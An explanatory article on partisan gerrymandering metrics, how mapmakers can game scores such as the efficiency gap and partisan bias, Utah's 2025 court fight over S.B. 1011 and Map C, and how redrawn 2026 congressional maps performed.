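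A mapmaker may be able to game a score without an optimiser. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord and colleagues ran 100,000 ordinary recombination steps for each state they studied and looked through the resulting maps. In North Carolina, using an election in which Republicans had about 53% of the vote, they found maps with 11 Republican seats out of 13 whose partisan Gini scores were among the best 3%. In Texas, maps with 30 Republican seats out of 36 were more common among those with a mean-median difference near zero than among all the maps. DeFord and colleagues call the practical versions of these scores "eminently gameable".

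Mapmakers have been advised to aim for a score of zero. *Bounds and Bugs* cites an expert report to Michigan's redistricting commission that used the mean-median difference, and news reports that the commission was advised to keep that difference within limits around zero. It also quotes two consultants to a Wisconsin court, who wrote in 2024 that zero was the preferable value for the partisan bias score.

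### How often scores disagree

A state's choice of score matters partly because two scores can favour different parties on the same map. The efficiency gap and the declination did so on 14% of all the neutral maps in Ramsay's comparison. The rate was 19% for the efficiency gap and the partisan bias score, and 20% for the efficiency gap and the mean-median difference. It was highest, at 44%, for plain disproportionality and a measure called lopsided outcomes, which compares the parties' average winning margins. Only one pair of scores never favoured different parties, because their definitions make that impossible.

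How often the measures disagree depends heavily on the state. Ramsay sorts them into three groups: those that compare seats with an expected share, those that detect packing and cracking, and those that measure symmetry. In New York, the expected-seat measures all pointed one way and the packing measures all pointed the other on 76% of the maps. In Wisconsin and Michigan, where the parties are close, this happened on fewer than 1%. But measures can also disagree often in a fairly balanced state. Ohio leans only about 3.6 points from even, and the three packing measures disagreed with one another on 70% of its maps.

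These figures somewhat exaggerate the practical problem because they reflect only which party a measure favours. If one score is just above zero and another is just below, they count as a conflict even though both indicate a nearly balanced map. But some conflicts are large. Ramsay describes a New York map in which the Democrats' share of seats is almost 25 percentage points higher than their share of the vote, while all three symmetry measures show a slight Republican advantage.

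When methods for detecting gerrymandering disagree, mapmakers can defend a map with whichever score suits them, and requiring several methods may not settle the question. *Assessing Gerrymandering after the 2020 Census* (2025) applied several methods to the congressional maps of the 37 states with at least three districts. The methods all indicated gerrymandering in four states and none in 12. The evidence was mixed in the other 21.

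### The case for the scores

Supporters of these scores can fairly object that the checks treat them as stand-alone rules, which few of their inventors intended. Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015) suggested the 8% limit on the efficiency gap only for state houses, and a limit of two seats for congressional maps. In both cases, a map over the limit would be presumed unconstitutional only if the imbalance was likely to last until the next redistricting. Two seats is a tighter limit than 8% only in states with more than 25 districts, so the original proposal would have been stricter for Texas and looser for the other five congressional maps in the study by Ratliff and colleagues.

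A deeper objection concerns what the scores are for. Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2021), in *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems*, argue that symmetry is about how a map would treat the parties in future elections, so the number of seats a party won in a past one cannot settle whether the map is fair. They also think it a mistake to look only at a tied vote when a tie is unlikely. Their preferred measure can be calculated at any vote share V:

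bias at V = [A's seat share with V of the vote − B's seat share with V of the vote] / 2.

In one of their examples, Democrats have 10%, 15%, 20% and 55% of the vote in a state's four districts, an average of 25%. If every district swung equally until the statewide vote was tied, Democrats would still win only one seat, so the partisan bias score is −25 points. But Democrats win one seat with 25% of the vote, and under the same uniform swing Republicans with 25% would win none. The bias at 25% is therefore 12.5 points in the Democrats' favour, which fits the ordinary impression that they have done well.

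This measure also removes the contradiction between DeFord and Veomett's two invented elections. Under uniform swing, B would win nine of the ten seats in either election if it had 60% of the vote, just as A does, so the bias at 60% is zero for both. A map can therefore be perfectly fair by this standard and still give a party 90% of the seats for 60% of the vote. Scoring the whole seats-votes curve does not prevent this either, since the partisan Gini score does that and was nearly zero for the North Carolina maps with 11 Republican seats. Katz and colleagues would replace exact uniform swing with a model that includes random variation, which might change the scores of particular maps, but symmetry would still not limit how many seats a party can win.

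Whether that counts as gaming depends on the goal. Symmetry scores fail badly if the goal is to stop a party from winning as many seats as possible. But if the goal is for each party to get the same number of seats for the same votes, a lopsided result is acceptable as long as the other party really could win just as heavily. DeFord and colleagues accept that this is a coherent definition of fairness. But laws and websites tend to present the scores as protection against gerrymandering, which most people understand as a party trying to win as many seats as it can.

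The two sides are closer on practical use than the tone of their exchange suggests. Katz and colleagues say that courts rarely rely on numerical cut-offs alone and should treat symmetry as one part of a wider test. In their reply, DeFord and colleagues take this as agreement that the simplified scores are unsuitable for redistricting reform. They add that they never wanted symmetry to be used mechanically and were worried that it would be.

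Another defence is that scores should be used with a neutral baseline. Ratliff and colleagues tested this too, using 20,000 neutral maps for each of the 18 cases. The efficiency gap, the declination and the GEO metric flagged the same actual maps as outliers that a plain seat count did, so they added little to the count. The mean-median difference flagged three maps that looked ordinary on the other measures, and it missed Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, which the others flagged.

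That last result seems to conflict with Pegden's testimony against the same map, in which he relied on the mean-median difference. But he tested how fragile the difference was, not where the map ranked among neutral maps. The score can also change depending on which past votes are used, and Ratliff and colleagues used only the 2016 Senate race.

### Do tighter limits or more scores help?

For the efficiency gap, a tighter limit would certainly exclude more lopsided maps, because the formula ties seats to votes. With equal turnout, a limit of 8% means that

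largest seat share allowed = 1/2 + 2 × (V − 1/2) + 0.08.

A party with half the vote can win at most 58% of the seats, and a party with 55% of the vote can win at most 68%. Halving the limit would lower both maximums by four percentage points.

However, some states may have no map that meets the 8% limit. If a party has more than 79% of the vote, its efficiency gap is beyond −8% even when it wins every seat. *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (2017) credits this point to Mira Bernstein and Moon Duchin. The paper's theorem shows that a small efficiency gap can also conflict with compactness. Geography can also make the limit hard to meet at less extreme vote shares. In Massachusetts and Oklahoma, 5,000 neutral steps produced no congressional map within the limit.

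A limit centred on zero can also help one party. In Pennsylvania's lower house, none of the neutral maps that Ratliff and colleagues drew had an efficiency gap in the Democrats' favour. The same limit in both directions therefore took 22 seats from Republicans in the search and none from Democrats. One could centre the limit on each state's neutral maps, but the public might then think the law treated the parties unequally. This would also require a baseline, and with a baseline, one could compare seat counts directly instead.

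Adding scores can never make a rule looser, since a map has to pass all of them. How much it tightens the rule depends on the state. In Texas, passing all four limits would hold Democrats to about 13 congressional seats, the same as the efficiency gap limit alone. In Pennsylvania's legislature, four limits restrained the Democrats no more than one did. Requirements can also conflict. The Clean Missouri reform required both a small efficiency gap and competitive districts, but according to Ratliff and colleagues, no map could have achieved both.

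Ratliff and colleagues recommend the GEO metric as a first check for people who can't build a baseline. They helped invent the metric, and it did not do especially well in their own tests. Under the GEO limit, parties could match or beat their unrestricted total in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 6 of 32 for the efficiency gap and 5 of 34 for the declination. They advise reading the two parties' counts separately rather than using the ratio, but their searches did not test whether that would be harder to game.

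### Rules that change how people vote

The most direct rule would ban any map whose seat count is an outlier among neutral maps. A mapmaker could still choose the best map within the permitted range but could not exceed that range through clever drawing, because the rule limits seats, which are what the mapmaker wants. The limit depends on past votes, though, and a party has some influence over those.

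In *Meddling Metrics*, Brubach, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020) model this as a game with two rounds of drawing and voting. The majority party draws a map, everyone votes, the party that won the most seats draws a new map, and everyone votes again. The rule bans any map whose seat count, calculated from the latest votes, is rare among the possible maps.

The smallest example has nine voters on a three-by-three grid, with three Blue voters in the top row and six Red voters below. There are ten ways to divide the grid into three connected districts of three voters. Dividing it into columns gives Red all three seats, and the other nine maps give Red two. If the rule bans results that occur in only one map out of ten, Red can't use the column map.

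Red can get around the ban by drawing a legal map and having one Red voter in a safe Red district vote for Blue. Red still wins two seats, but in the new voting record one column has two Blue votes and one Red, so the column map appears to give Red two seats, like all the others. Red adopts the column map, everyone votes for their own party, and Red wins all three seats. Over the two elections, Red gets five seats instead of four. If a Blue voter tries to correct the record by voting for Red, Blue either loses its only seat at once or, under some starting maps, only forces Red to have a second voter switch.

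Brubach and colleagues examined all 3,268,760 ways to place 15 majority voters on a five-by-five grid to see how common such opportunities are. They compared all 4,006 possible maps and banned seat counts that occurred in fewer than 2% of them. In about half of the arrangements, the majority could win all five seats with a legal map without insincere voting. In most of the rest, insincere voting won it an extra seat. The method failed in fewer than 200,000 arrangements.

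The researchers also tested real votes from North Carolina. A panel of retired judges from both parties had drawn a map that would give Republicans 9 of 13 congressional seats, while the legislature's 2016 map gave them 10 and was an outlier. The researchers changed Republican votes to Democratic ones in a group of precincts where the change would not lose Republicans a seat under the judges' map. With the altered votes, the 2016 map gave Republicans 9 seats and was no longer an outlier.

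This is a weak forecast of how parties would behave. The North Carolina version doesn't let Democrats respond, and no party can tell thousands of its supporters to vote for the other side. Brubach and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that hacked voting machines might be the nearest real equivalent. It is easier to imagine a milder version, in which a party spends less on turnout where low support would later make a favourable map look ordinary.

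The grids also show that banning outliers can rule out proportional maps even when nobody is cheating. When 20 of the 25 voters belonged to one party, a proportional result was the most common one in only 6.9% of the arrangements. In many others, proportional maps existed but were so rare that they could count as outliers.

Brubach and colleagues expect that a rule based on several past elections would be harder to game. They particularly favour including statewide races, such as governor or senator, which have no district lines and where a party that throws away votes may lose the office.

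## Utah's attempt to fix a fairness score in law

On October 6, 2025, Utah's legislature wrote two symmetry scores into law and enacted a congressional map, known as Map C, that passed both. Five weeks later, state judge Dianna Gibson blocked the law and the map and ordered the state to use a different one. The two scores ruled out nearly every map with a Democratic seat, so nobody in Utah needed a search program to find a lopsided map that scored well.

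Utah has four seats in Congress. Republicans nearly always win its statewide elections by 20 points or more, and its Democrats are concentrated in Salt Lake County, which has too many people for a single district. In 2018 voters approved Proposition 4, which bans any map that "purposefully or unduly favors or disfavors" a party. It ranks the criteria for drawing maps, with equal population first, whole cities and counties second and compactness third. It bars legislators from considering partisan data while drawing a map and requires them to check the result with the "best available" statistical methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry".

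The legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020 and in 2021 adopted a map that divided Salt Lake County among all four districts. The League of Women Voters of Utah, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and several voters sued. In 2024 the Utah Supreme Court held that legislators may impair a government reform passed by voters only if they have a compelling reason and go no further than that reason requires. Judge Gibson struck down the repeal and the 2021 map in August 2025, according to *Ruling and Order*, the judge's decision of November 10, 2025. The legislature had until October 6 to enact a new map, and the state needed a final one by November 10 for the 2026 elections.

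### Three tests and a partisan index

The Utah Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), usually called S.B. 1011, defined three tests for congressional maps. All three use a partisan index, which averages each party's share of the vote in the last three elections for president, governor, attorney general, treasurer and auditor.

The first is the partisan bias test, which requires a score of exactly zero, meaning that each party must win half of the seats in a simulated tied vote. If the number of seats is odd, the result may be off by half a seat. The second is the mean-median difference, which must not exceed 2%.

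The third test compares the map with an ensemble of at least 4,000 maps drawn by sequential Monte Carlo. The analyst ranks each map's districts from worst to best for one party and averages the party's share at each rank across the ensemble. The test then uses

ranked marginal deviation = √[((d₁ − m₁)² + … + (d_k − m_k)²) / k],

where d₁ is the party's share in its worst district, m₁ is the ensemble's average for the worst district, and so on up to the best. Suppose the averages are 43, 66, 69 and 70, and a proposed map has 56, 58, 66 and 68. The deviations are 13, −8, −3 and −2 points, so the result is √(246/4), or about 7.8 points. A map fails if its deviation is larger than those of 95% of the ensemble. It has to pass twice, once against the whole ensemble and once after the analyst has "culled" every map that fails the partisan bias test. The formula measures only distance from the typical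 map, so a map can fail it whichever party it helps.

A map that passed all three tests could not count as unduly favouring a party. If it passed the ensemble test, challengers who accused the legislature of deliberately favouring a party would need "clear and convincing evidence". Judges had to base their review on the results of the three tests, so they could not consider the efficiency gap or any other measure.

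### The Utah paradox

The table illustrates the two scores using two maps of an invented state with four equal districts, where 62% of voters are Republican. It gives the Republican share in each district under each map, and positive scores indicate a Republican advantage.

| | 43, 66, 69, 70 | 56, 58, 66, 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Republican shares at a tied vote | 31, 54, 57, 58 | 44, 46, 54, 56 |
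| Partisan bias score | +25 points | 0 |
| Mean-median difference | +5.5 points | 0 |
| Efficiency gap | +1% | +26% |

Both symmetry scores rate the map that elects a Democrat as a Republican gerrymander and the map that elects none as perfectly fair. The efficiency gap ranks the two maps in the opposite order.

The partisan bias score depends only on how many districts are above a party's average, so a four-district map scores zero only if two districts are above the Republican average of 62% and two are below it. When Democrats live close together, a compact district around them takes in so many that the other three all end up above the average. To bring a second district below the average, the mapmaker usually has to take Democrats out of the only district they could win.

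A map with a Democratic seat can still pass both tests, but only if it also has a very Republican district. The median of four districts is the average of the middle two, so if the median can be at most 64%, the middle two can add up to at most 128. All four add up to 248, so the lowest and highest must add up to at least 120. A district at 43% therefore requires another at 77% or more, as in 43, 58, 70 and 77. Depending on where voters live, such a district may be impossible to draw, or possible only by splitting cities and counties.

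DeFord and colleagues had described this problem in *Implementing partisan symmetry*, years before the legislature wrote its bill, and called it the Utah paradox. Katz, King and Rosenblatt replied that the problem came partly from how their critics used the measure. They objected to numerical cut-offs and, in passages that Gibson quotes, argued that a seats-votes curve makes sense only for a whole legislature and that it is "not reasonable" to treat one state's congressional districts as a whole legislature.

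They conceded that where one party is sure of its majority, the promise that the other would be treated equally if it ever won more votes "seems empty". They suggested a second standard there, which combines symmetry with protection for the minority party, and said that Republican decision-makers in Utah would prefer symmetry alone. The dispute is again largely about goals, because equal treatment at equal votes does not help a party that never wins that many votes.

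The paradox remains if we measure bias at the vote a party actually gets, as Katz and his co-authors prefer, instead of at a tied vote. Under the first map in the invented state, Republicans win three of the four seats with 62% of the vote, while Democrats would win all four with 62%, so the bias at 62% is 12.5 points in the Democrats' favour. Under the second map, either party would win all four seats with 62%, so the bias is zero. This measure at least identifies the first map as better for Democrats, but it still gives the perfect score to the second, under which they win no seats.

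The efficiency gap has its own weakness in a state with few seats. Each of Utah's four seats is worth 25 percentage points of seat share, so the score jumps by 25 points whenever one changes hands. If Republicans win 62% of the vote, three seats give them a score close to zero. Above 68.75%, four seats would score closer to zero than three. The legislature's experts called the measure too coarse for Utah, and Luz Escamilla, a Democratic senator on the redistricting committee, agreed that it did not suit a state with fewer than six districts.

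### What the partisan bias test removed

Jowei Chen, who had drawn the neutral maps for the Pennsylvania challengers, drew 10,000 maps for the Utah plaintiffs, following Proposition 4's criteria in their ranked order. Under the bill's partisan index, 9,993 of them had a Democratic-leaning district, nearly always in northern Salt Lake County. Only 11 of the 10,000 passed the partisan bias test, and 6 of those 11 were all-Republican. Only 6 had a mean-median difference under 2%.

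The legislature's side disputed Chen's maps, but the test had much the same effect on maps from other programs. One set came from the ALARM Project, a group of academic researchers who publish simulated maps for every state. Another came from Sean Trende, an elections analyst who drew Map C for the legislature.

| Ensemble | Maps with a Democratic seat that passed | All-Republican maps that passed |
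|---|---|---|
| Chen | 5 of 9,993 | 6 of 7 |
| ALARM | 130 of 2,724 (5%) | 3,037 of 3,277 (93%) |
| Trende, first set | 6,734 of 60,399 (11%) | 34,143 of 39,601 (86%) |

Michael Barber, a political scientist at Brigham Young University who also testified for the legislature, produced a fourth ensemble. About half of its maps had a Democratic seat, but only 6.5% of the maps that passed the partisan bias test did. Chen called the test "essentially just a filter" for whether a map has a Democratic district, and the choice of ensemble makes little difference to that conclusion.

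The test also conflicted with the rest of Proposition 4. In Trende's ensembles, maps that divided fewer counties and had more compact districts were more likely to fail it. A mapmaker who followed the proposition's ranked criteria closely would therefore have had trouble obeying S.B. 1011.

Map C passed the partisan bias test and had a mean-median difference of 1.45 points. By Chen's index, its least Republican district was 56.1% Republican, a higher share than in 99.97% of the neutral maps. The least Republican district in those maps was usually between 42.6% and 45.5% Republican. Barber found that Democrats would have carried none of Map C's districts in any of 13 recent statewide elections. Christopher Warshaw, a political scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, put the map's efficiency gap at 11.7% in the Republicans' favour. That figure includes the 2022 Senate race, in which Warshaw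 counted the independent Evan McMullin as the Democrats' candidate. Without that race, Barber got 18%.

### Whose baseline?

S.B. 1011's third test was not rigged in the same way, at least before culling, but its result depended on who supplied the ensemble. Trende had told legislators that Map C was within the normal range of the ALARM maps and of his own two ensembles. But Map C's ranked marginal deviation was larger than that of 99.99% of Chen's maps, so against that ensemble it failed the legislature's own test of intent. Gibson accepted only Chen's ensemble as a neutral baseline.

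The ALARM maps were competently made, but under the wrong rules. They followed the criteria in the law that replaced Proposition 4, including one to preserve the cores of earlier districts.

Trende's two ensembles had 100,000 maps each. Trende's report described the maps as contiguous, but nearly half of those in the first ensemble and about 42% in the second had at least one district in separate pieces. The program also ignored the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake County, so it could divide them without limit. Maps in the first ensemble most often had eight county divisions, while all of Chen's maps had three, the fewest possible.

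Chen showed that these faults skewed the maps toward Republicans. In the first set, the share of all-Republican maps rose from 34.5% among maps whose districts were all connected to 75% among maps with no connected districts. Maps with more county divisions were also less likely to have a Democratic seat. A program that doesn't account for county lines mixes voters from different places until each district resembles the state as a whole, which is Republican. Chen then kept only the maps with four or fewer county divisions. Compared with those, Map C's least Republican district was outside the normal range.

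The disconnected districts explain only a small part of the difference. Even among the fully connected maps in Trende's first set, 34.5% were all-Republican, compared with 0.07% of Chen's. Most of the gap must come from how strictly each program kept cities and counties whole and districts compact.

Barber's ensemble had 50,000 maps. Barber's report described a program that minimised county splits, but the program's instructions did not count Salt Lake County as a county. Because splitting that county did not add to the total, the program put most of its dividing lines there. Almost two-thirds of the maps split the county among all four districts, and fewer than 2% split it between two, the minimum that equal population requires. Barber called this an intentional design, and acknowledged knowing that the county had Utah's one large concentration of Democratic voters.

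The ensemble also contained many duplicates. Of the 50,000 maps, only 14,668 were distinct, 41,629 were identical to at least one other, and one map appeared 113 times in a row. Sequential Monte Carlo copies promising maps, so some repetition is normal, and Barber argued that a map which did well on the criteria deserved the extra weight. But the plaintiffs' lawyers produced a map with an oddly shaped district that appeared 15 times in the ensemble. The likely cause was Barber's population limit, which allowed districts to vary by only 0.1%. Trende, the legislature's other expert, testified that software which can only assign whole precincts stops working properly under so tight a limit.

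Barber objected that Chen's ensemble produced a northern Salt Lake County district suspiciously often. Chen answered that Draper and Bluffdale, two cities in the south of the county, extend into Utah County, so a program that avoids splitting cities and counties will tend to join southern Salt Lake County to Utah County and keep the north together. Chen's code is not public, but the other experts received it and identified no errors.

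In *Rucho*, the U.S. Supreme Court had dismissed baselines of this kind as indeterminate. Utah's dispute shows why, since the share of all-Republican maps ranged from almost none to about half, depending on the ensemble. It also suggests an answer, because Proposition 4 lists its criteria in order. Gibson could therefore reject an ensemble for breaking a stated rule without first deciding how many seats Democrats should win. She still had to decide how strictly to read the phrase "to the greatest extent practicable", and the strict reading favoured Chen.

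### The legislature's case

The Utah Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Brief in Support of 2025 Congressional Plan* presents S.B. 1011 as an attempt to make a vague law workable. Proposition 4 does not define undue favour or specify which methods are best, and Gibson had ruled in August that the legislature "retains discretion" to determine them. With published formulas, anyone can check a map before legislators vote on it. The legislature also held two public hearings, released its data and code, and received more than 10,000 comments. Democrats on the committee had complained that an early draft relied on a single test, and Escamilla had proposed adding the mean-median difference and an ensemble analysis. The final bill included both. After the hearing, the *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* went further, claiming that the legislature had sole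 discretion over the choice of tests.

Gibson replied that the legislature could use its discretion to carry out the initiative but not to defeat it. Proposition 4 refers to "measures" of symmetry in the plural and treats them as one kind of evidence among several. Courts in other states, including Ohio, have applied similar bans without a formula. Even the legislature's witnesses disliked relying on one or two cut-offs. Katz testified against such rules and had declined to use the mean-median difference in an earlier case because one party dominated the state. Barber's report recommended using several suitable measures, comparing them with a neutral ensemble and reading them together.

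The formulas were also less clear than the legislature suggested. The bill defined undue favour as being asymmetrical and failing the mean-median test, so read literally, it might cover only maps that fail both tests. It also set the mean-median limit at "a 2% deviation from the mean", which both sides took to mean two percentage points. If it meant 2% of the mean, the limit for Republicans would be about 1.3 points, and Map C would fail.

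A better argument for the legislature is that no party is owed a seat. In its brief, the legislature defines fairness as treating parties equally at equal levels of support, and argues that a plan can be fair even when the winner's share of seats exceeds its share of votes. Proposition 4 does not guarantee proportional results or a Democratic seat. This is compatible with the reasoning of Gibson, who followed the Ohio Supreme Court in holding that a party's advantage is undue only when it exceeds what neutral criteria and the state's geography naturally produce. If most of Chen's maps had produced only Republican seats, the same reasoning would have counted in favour of Map C.

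The legislature also accused the plaintiffs of gerrymandering for the Democrats. Both maps the plaintiffs had offered failed at least one of the bill's tests. Map 1 failed both score tests, with a mean-median difference of 5.82 points, but passed the ensemble test when Gibson compared it with Chen's maps. It was a lightly edited version of one of Chen's 10,000 maps, so the plaintiffs could have picked the one that suited them best. They had little to gain by this, since almost all the maps had one Democratic seat. The least Republican district in Map 1 was about 43% Republican, well within the usual range, and the map's efficiency gap was 2.4% in the Democrats' favour.

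The charge is stronger against Map 2. Kassra Oskooii, a political scientist working for the plaintiffs, revised Map C to divide fewer cities and counties. About 85% of the population stayed in the same districts, but the least Republican district went from 56.1% Republican to about 47%. Map 2 passed the partisan bias test, narrowly missed the mean-median limit at 2.38 points, and failed the ensemble test even against Chen's maps, though by much less than Map C. Gibson took Map 2 as further evidence that neutral criteria could not explain Map C's tilt. It is weaker evidence than the ensemble because it is a single revision by one side's expert. Oskooii used software without partisan data, but most people who study Utah elections know where the state's Democrats live.

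Gibson also found that Map C divided more places than necessary. It cut three cities into 11 pieces, while Maps 1 and 2 each split only one city, into two pieces. The legislature replied that six of the 11 pieces were in Millcreek, which has very irregular borders, and that those six were in only two districts. It said it had divided Utah County an extra time to keep Bluffdale whole, and noted that nobody lives in the part of Bluffdale that crosses the county line.

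### How much does the record show about intent?

Gibson concluded that Map C favoured Republicans both unduly and purposefully. The evidence of its effect is strong, but the evidence of purpose is mostly circumstantial and varies in quality.

Chen found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 neutral maps were all-Republican. Gibson wrote that the odds of neutral criteria alone producing Map C's skew were less than 1 in 1,000. She gave the statistics more weight than they deserve, because Chen's figure is not the probability that the people who made Map C had neutral motives.

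The way Trende drew the map looks bad for the legislature but does not settle the matter. Trende started from the 2021 map, which split Salt Lake County into quarters, and joined the quarters in pairs. The software, Dave's Redistricting App, displayed each precinct's partisan lean throughout. Senator Scott Sandall, who co-chaired the redistricting committee, had repeatedly criticised another map because its author had used the same program with such data displayed. Trende denied considering the data and said it was too old to be useful. Gibson did not accept that the data was useless, but added that Trende did not appear to have chosen the program in order to see it.

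Trende also drew a map with a district in the northern part of Salt Lake County, but the committee's leaders left it out when they published five others. The score cannot be the reason, because every map Trende submitted passed the partisan bias test. The bill applied the test only to congressional maps, although Trende had told the committee that it was more useful for chambers with many districts. Utah's own legislative maps would have failed it. The legislature could answer that only the congressional map was before the court, but a general belief in symmetry would not explain why the bill exempted legislative maps.

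The legislature's main defence was that its members voted without partisan information. Staff removed partisan remarks from the public comments, and Trende told the committee only whether each map passed. But in Utah a pass indicated the likely partisan result, since 96% of the ALARM maps that passed the partisan bias test were all-Republican. A legislator who knew about the paradox could infer this, while one who did not might have voted for Map C in good faith. Gibson cited no instruction to shut the Democrats out, and there is no sign that anyone searched for the most Republican map the scores would allow.

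The ruling on S.B. 1011 was also preliminary. Gibson found that the bill likely violated the state constitution and suspended it while the case continued. The legislature could still argue for either score as one piece of evidence among others.

### After the ruling

The Utah Supreme Court had already refused the legislature's request to intervene after the August decision. Gibson's November order kept Map 1 in place until the legislature validly enacted another map or a higher court ruled otherwise, and Utah voted under that map in 2026. Republicans could also ask voters to weaken the state's redistricting commission. In July 2026, *McAdams win could give Utah lawmakers pause on reviving redistricting fight* (Higgins, 2026) reported new doubts about any such effort. Ben McAdams, a former congressman, had just won the Democratic primary in the new Salt Lake County district.

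McAdams won the seat in November, leading 72% to 25% in early returns, according to Gehrke's *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress* (2026). Republicans held the other three seats, some by smaller margins than usual. In the heavily Republican 4th District, the incumbent led the Democrat 53.2% to 39.8% in unofficial returns, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. Rep. Mike Kennedy wins by double-digits in 4th Congressional District* (2026).

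Utah's statewide congressional vote totals unexpectedly swung further toward the Democrats than any other state's (Alberty, 2026, *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state*). *How the blue wave would have hit Utah's old congressional map* (Schott, 2026) applied the 2026 votes to the 2021 map and found that Democrats led in two districts and all four were within three points. Schott's *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat* (2026) found that Democrats would also have won two seats under the legislature's alternative to the court's map.

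Gibson had ruled out the partisan bias test partly because a tied election in Utah was implausible, but a year later the state came close to one. The results matched the test's prediction. With the vote nearly tied, Democrats won one seat of four under Map 1, which had failed the test as pro-Republican, and would have led in two under the 2021 map, which had a perfect score. These recalculations assume that people would have voted the same way with different candidates, which is doubtful when one party's best-known candidate is running in a safe seat.

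In the 13 earlier elections that Barber examined, Map C would have given Democrats no seats, while Map 1 has a district they can expect to win in most years. Map C gives them a chance at two seats, but only in a rare landslide. The result therefore does not show that Map C was the fairer map for ordinary years. It also does not rule out that the legislature was trying to shut Democrats out, because in 2025 its members had only the earlier elections to go by.

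## When voters differ from the data the map was built on

A search program can only predict a map's seat count from past elections. The mapmaker uses that prediction as a proxy for the seats the party will win in future elections, and the two can differ, as they would have under Utah's 2021 map in 2026.

A party that tries to win more seats with the same number of supporters has to spread them more thinly, so a smaller shift in votes can undo the plan. American commentators call a map a dummymander if it loses seats for the party that drew it. Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* warns that moving supporters out of safe districts and into ones the other party holds can leave the safe districts vulnerable.

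### Eight narrow wins or six safe ones

Suppose a state has ten equal districts and party A has 48% of the vote. The mapmaker gives A 52% in eight districts and 32% in the other two, so A wins eight seats based on past votes. If A's share then falls by three points in every district, it drops to 49% in those eight, and A loses all ten seats with 45% of the vote.

A more cautious mapmaker could give A 56% in six districts and 36% in four. A would win only six seats on past votes, but it would keep all six after a swing of three points, or even five.

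Which map is better depends on how likely a bad swing is. Let p be the chance of a swing of more than two points against A, and ignore swings of six points or more. The average number of seats is then

8 × (1 − p) under the bold map and 6 under the cautious one,

so the bold map does better on average if p is less than 1/4. A party that mainly wants a majority should still choose the cautious map, because six seats of ten are enough.

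This calculation assumes that all districts swing together. If each of the eight districts instead moved independently, with a 1/4 chance of falling below half, A would still win six seats on average, but the chance of losing all eight would be (1/4)^8, or 1 in 65,536, instead of 1 in 4. Thin margins lead to a collapse only when something moves many districts at once, as a national wave does.

### The best map when votes are uncertain

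Economists have studied which map wins the most seats on average when the mapmaker is unsure how people will vote. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2026), in *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering*, start with a mapmaker who knows exactly how everyone will vote. A party with a majority wins every district by giving each the same mix of voters as the state. A party with a share m of less than half packs a fraction 1 − 2m of the voters, all opponents, into districts where it gets no votes. It spreads everyone else over districts that it wins with exactly half the vote, counting ties as wins. With 40% support, it packs 20% of the voters and wins 80% of the districts. It has no margin in the districts it wins, so it would lose every seat if the vote swung even slightly against it.

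To add uncertainty, Kolotilin and Wolitzky assume that a voter supports the mapmaker's party when

s ≥ r + t.

The mapmaker knows s, the voter's leaning, but not r, a shock that affects everyone in the district, or t, a shock that affects only that voter. A large r means a bad year for the party, and a strong district is one the party would win even then. Adding less favourable voters to strong districts lets the mapmaker create more such districts but makes each one weaker, and the best map balances the two effects.

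Suppose the mapmaker knows individual voters well but not which party the year will favor. Friedman and Holden studied this case in 2008 and found that packing opponents is a mistake. The mapmaker should instead put some of the party's most loyal supporters in a district with some of its firmest opponents. If the loyal supporters always vote for the party, a district with 51% of them is safe in any year, and the opponents who make up the other 49% waste their votes.

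Real mapmakers do not know voters that well. They work with precincts, and most precincts split much closer to 50–50 than to 100–0. If a party gets 65% in its best precincts and 35% in its worst, the same 51–49 mix gives it only 50.3% of the district, a majority that a tiny swing would reverse. Kolotilin and Wolitzky compared the two kinds of uncertainty using precinct returns from the 2016, 2018 and 2020 House elections, and found that uncertainty about individual voters is much larger. In that case, the familiar methods come close to the best possible result. Under these methods, a majority party makes its districts nearly alike, and a minority party packs its opponents and spreads its supporters over the remaining districts.

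The model ignores most legal and geographic limits, which Kolotilin and Wolitzky think often matter less than they seem to. A bigger obstacle to applying it is that its mapmaker knows how likely each size of swing is, while a real mapmaker has to estimate this from a handful of past elections. The model also maximises the average number of seats, so it makes no difference whether districts swing together or separately. A party that fears losing many seats in the same election would need a different calculation.

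### Seats predicted and seats won

Before the November 2026 elections, forecasts for the new congressional maps relied heavily on the 2024 presidential vote. The Texas Tribune (2025) calculated that Donald Trump would have carried 30 of Texas's 38 districts under the new lines instead of 27, and that Republicans would also have better odds in two districts that Democrats held but Trump had already carried. In June 2026, a story in Newsday put the net Republican gain from all the new maps at about 10 seats, if the districts voted as intended.

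The table compares the gains each party hoped for with the results. Most of the hoped-for figures come from the Associated Press' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026). The results for North Carolina, Tennessee, Louisiana and California are as of November 9.

| State | Party the map favoured | Hoped-for gain | Result for that party |
|---|---|---|---|
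| Texas | Republicans | 5 | Won one of five targets, lost two seats it held |
| Florida | Republicans | 4 | Missed at least three of four targets |
| Ohio | Republicans | 2 | Missed both targets, lost three seats it held |
| North Carolina | Republicans | 1 | Missed the target, trailed in six seats it held |
| Alabama | Republicans | 1 | Missed the target |
| Tennessee | Republicans | 1 | Won the target, trailed in a seat it held |
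| Louisiana | Republicans | 1 | Likely gain, after runoffs |
| Missouri | Republicans | 1 | None, because the map never took effect |
| California | Democrats | 5 | Gain of about five |

Missouri's voters rejected the state's blocked map on election day. Virginia's voters had approved a map that favoured Democrats in 10 of 11 districts, but the state did not use it in 2026.

The Republican maps faced a very large swing to the Democrats. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) had estimated that Democrats would need to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win the House, up from 3.1 before the redistricting. Harris had narrowly lost the popular vote, but Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points. Republicans' share of the House vote fell from 49.8% to 42.1%, and a uniform swing of that size turns a 54% district into a 46% one.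 By the Associated Press's estimates, Trump would have won over 54% of the vote in all but one of the districts Republicans hoped to gain, which is above the 53% that Kenny and colleagues required for a safe seat in their nationwide optimised maps.

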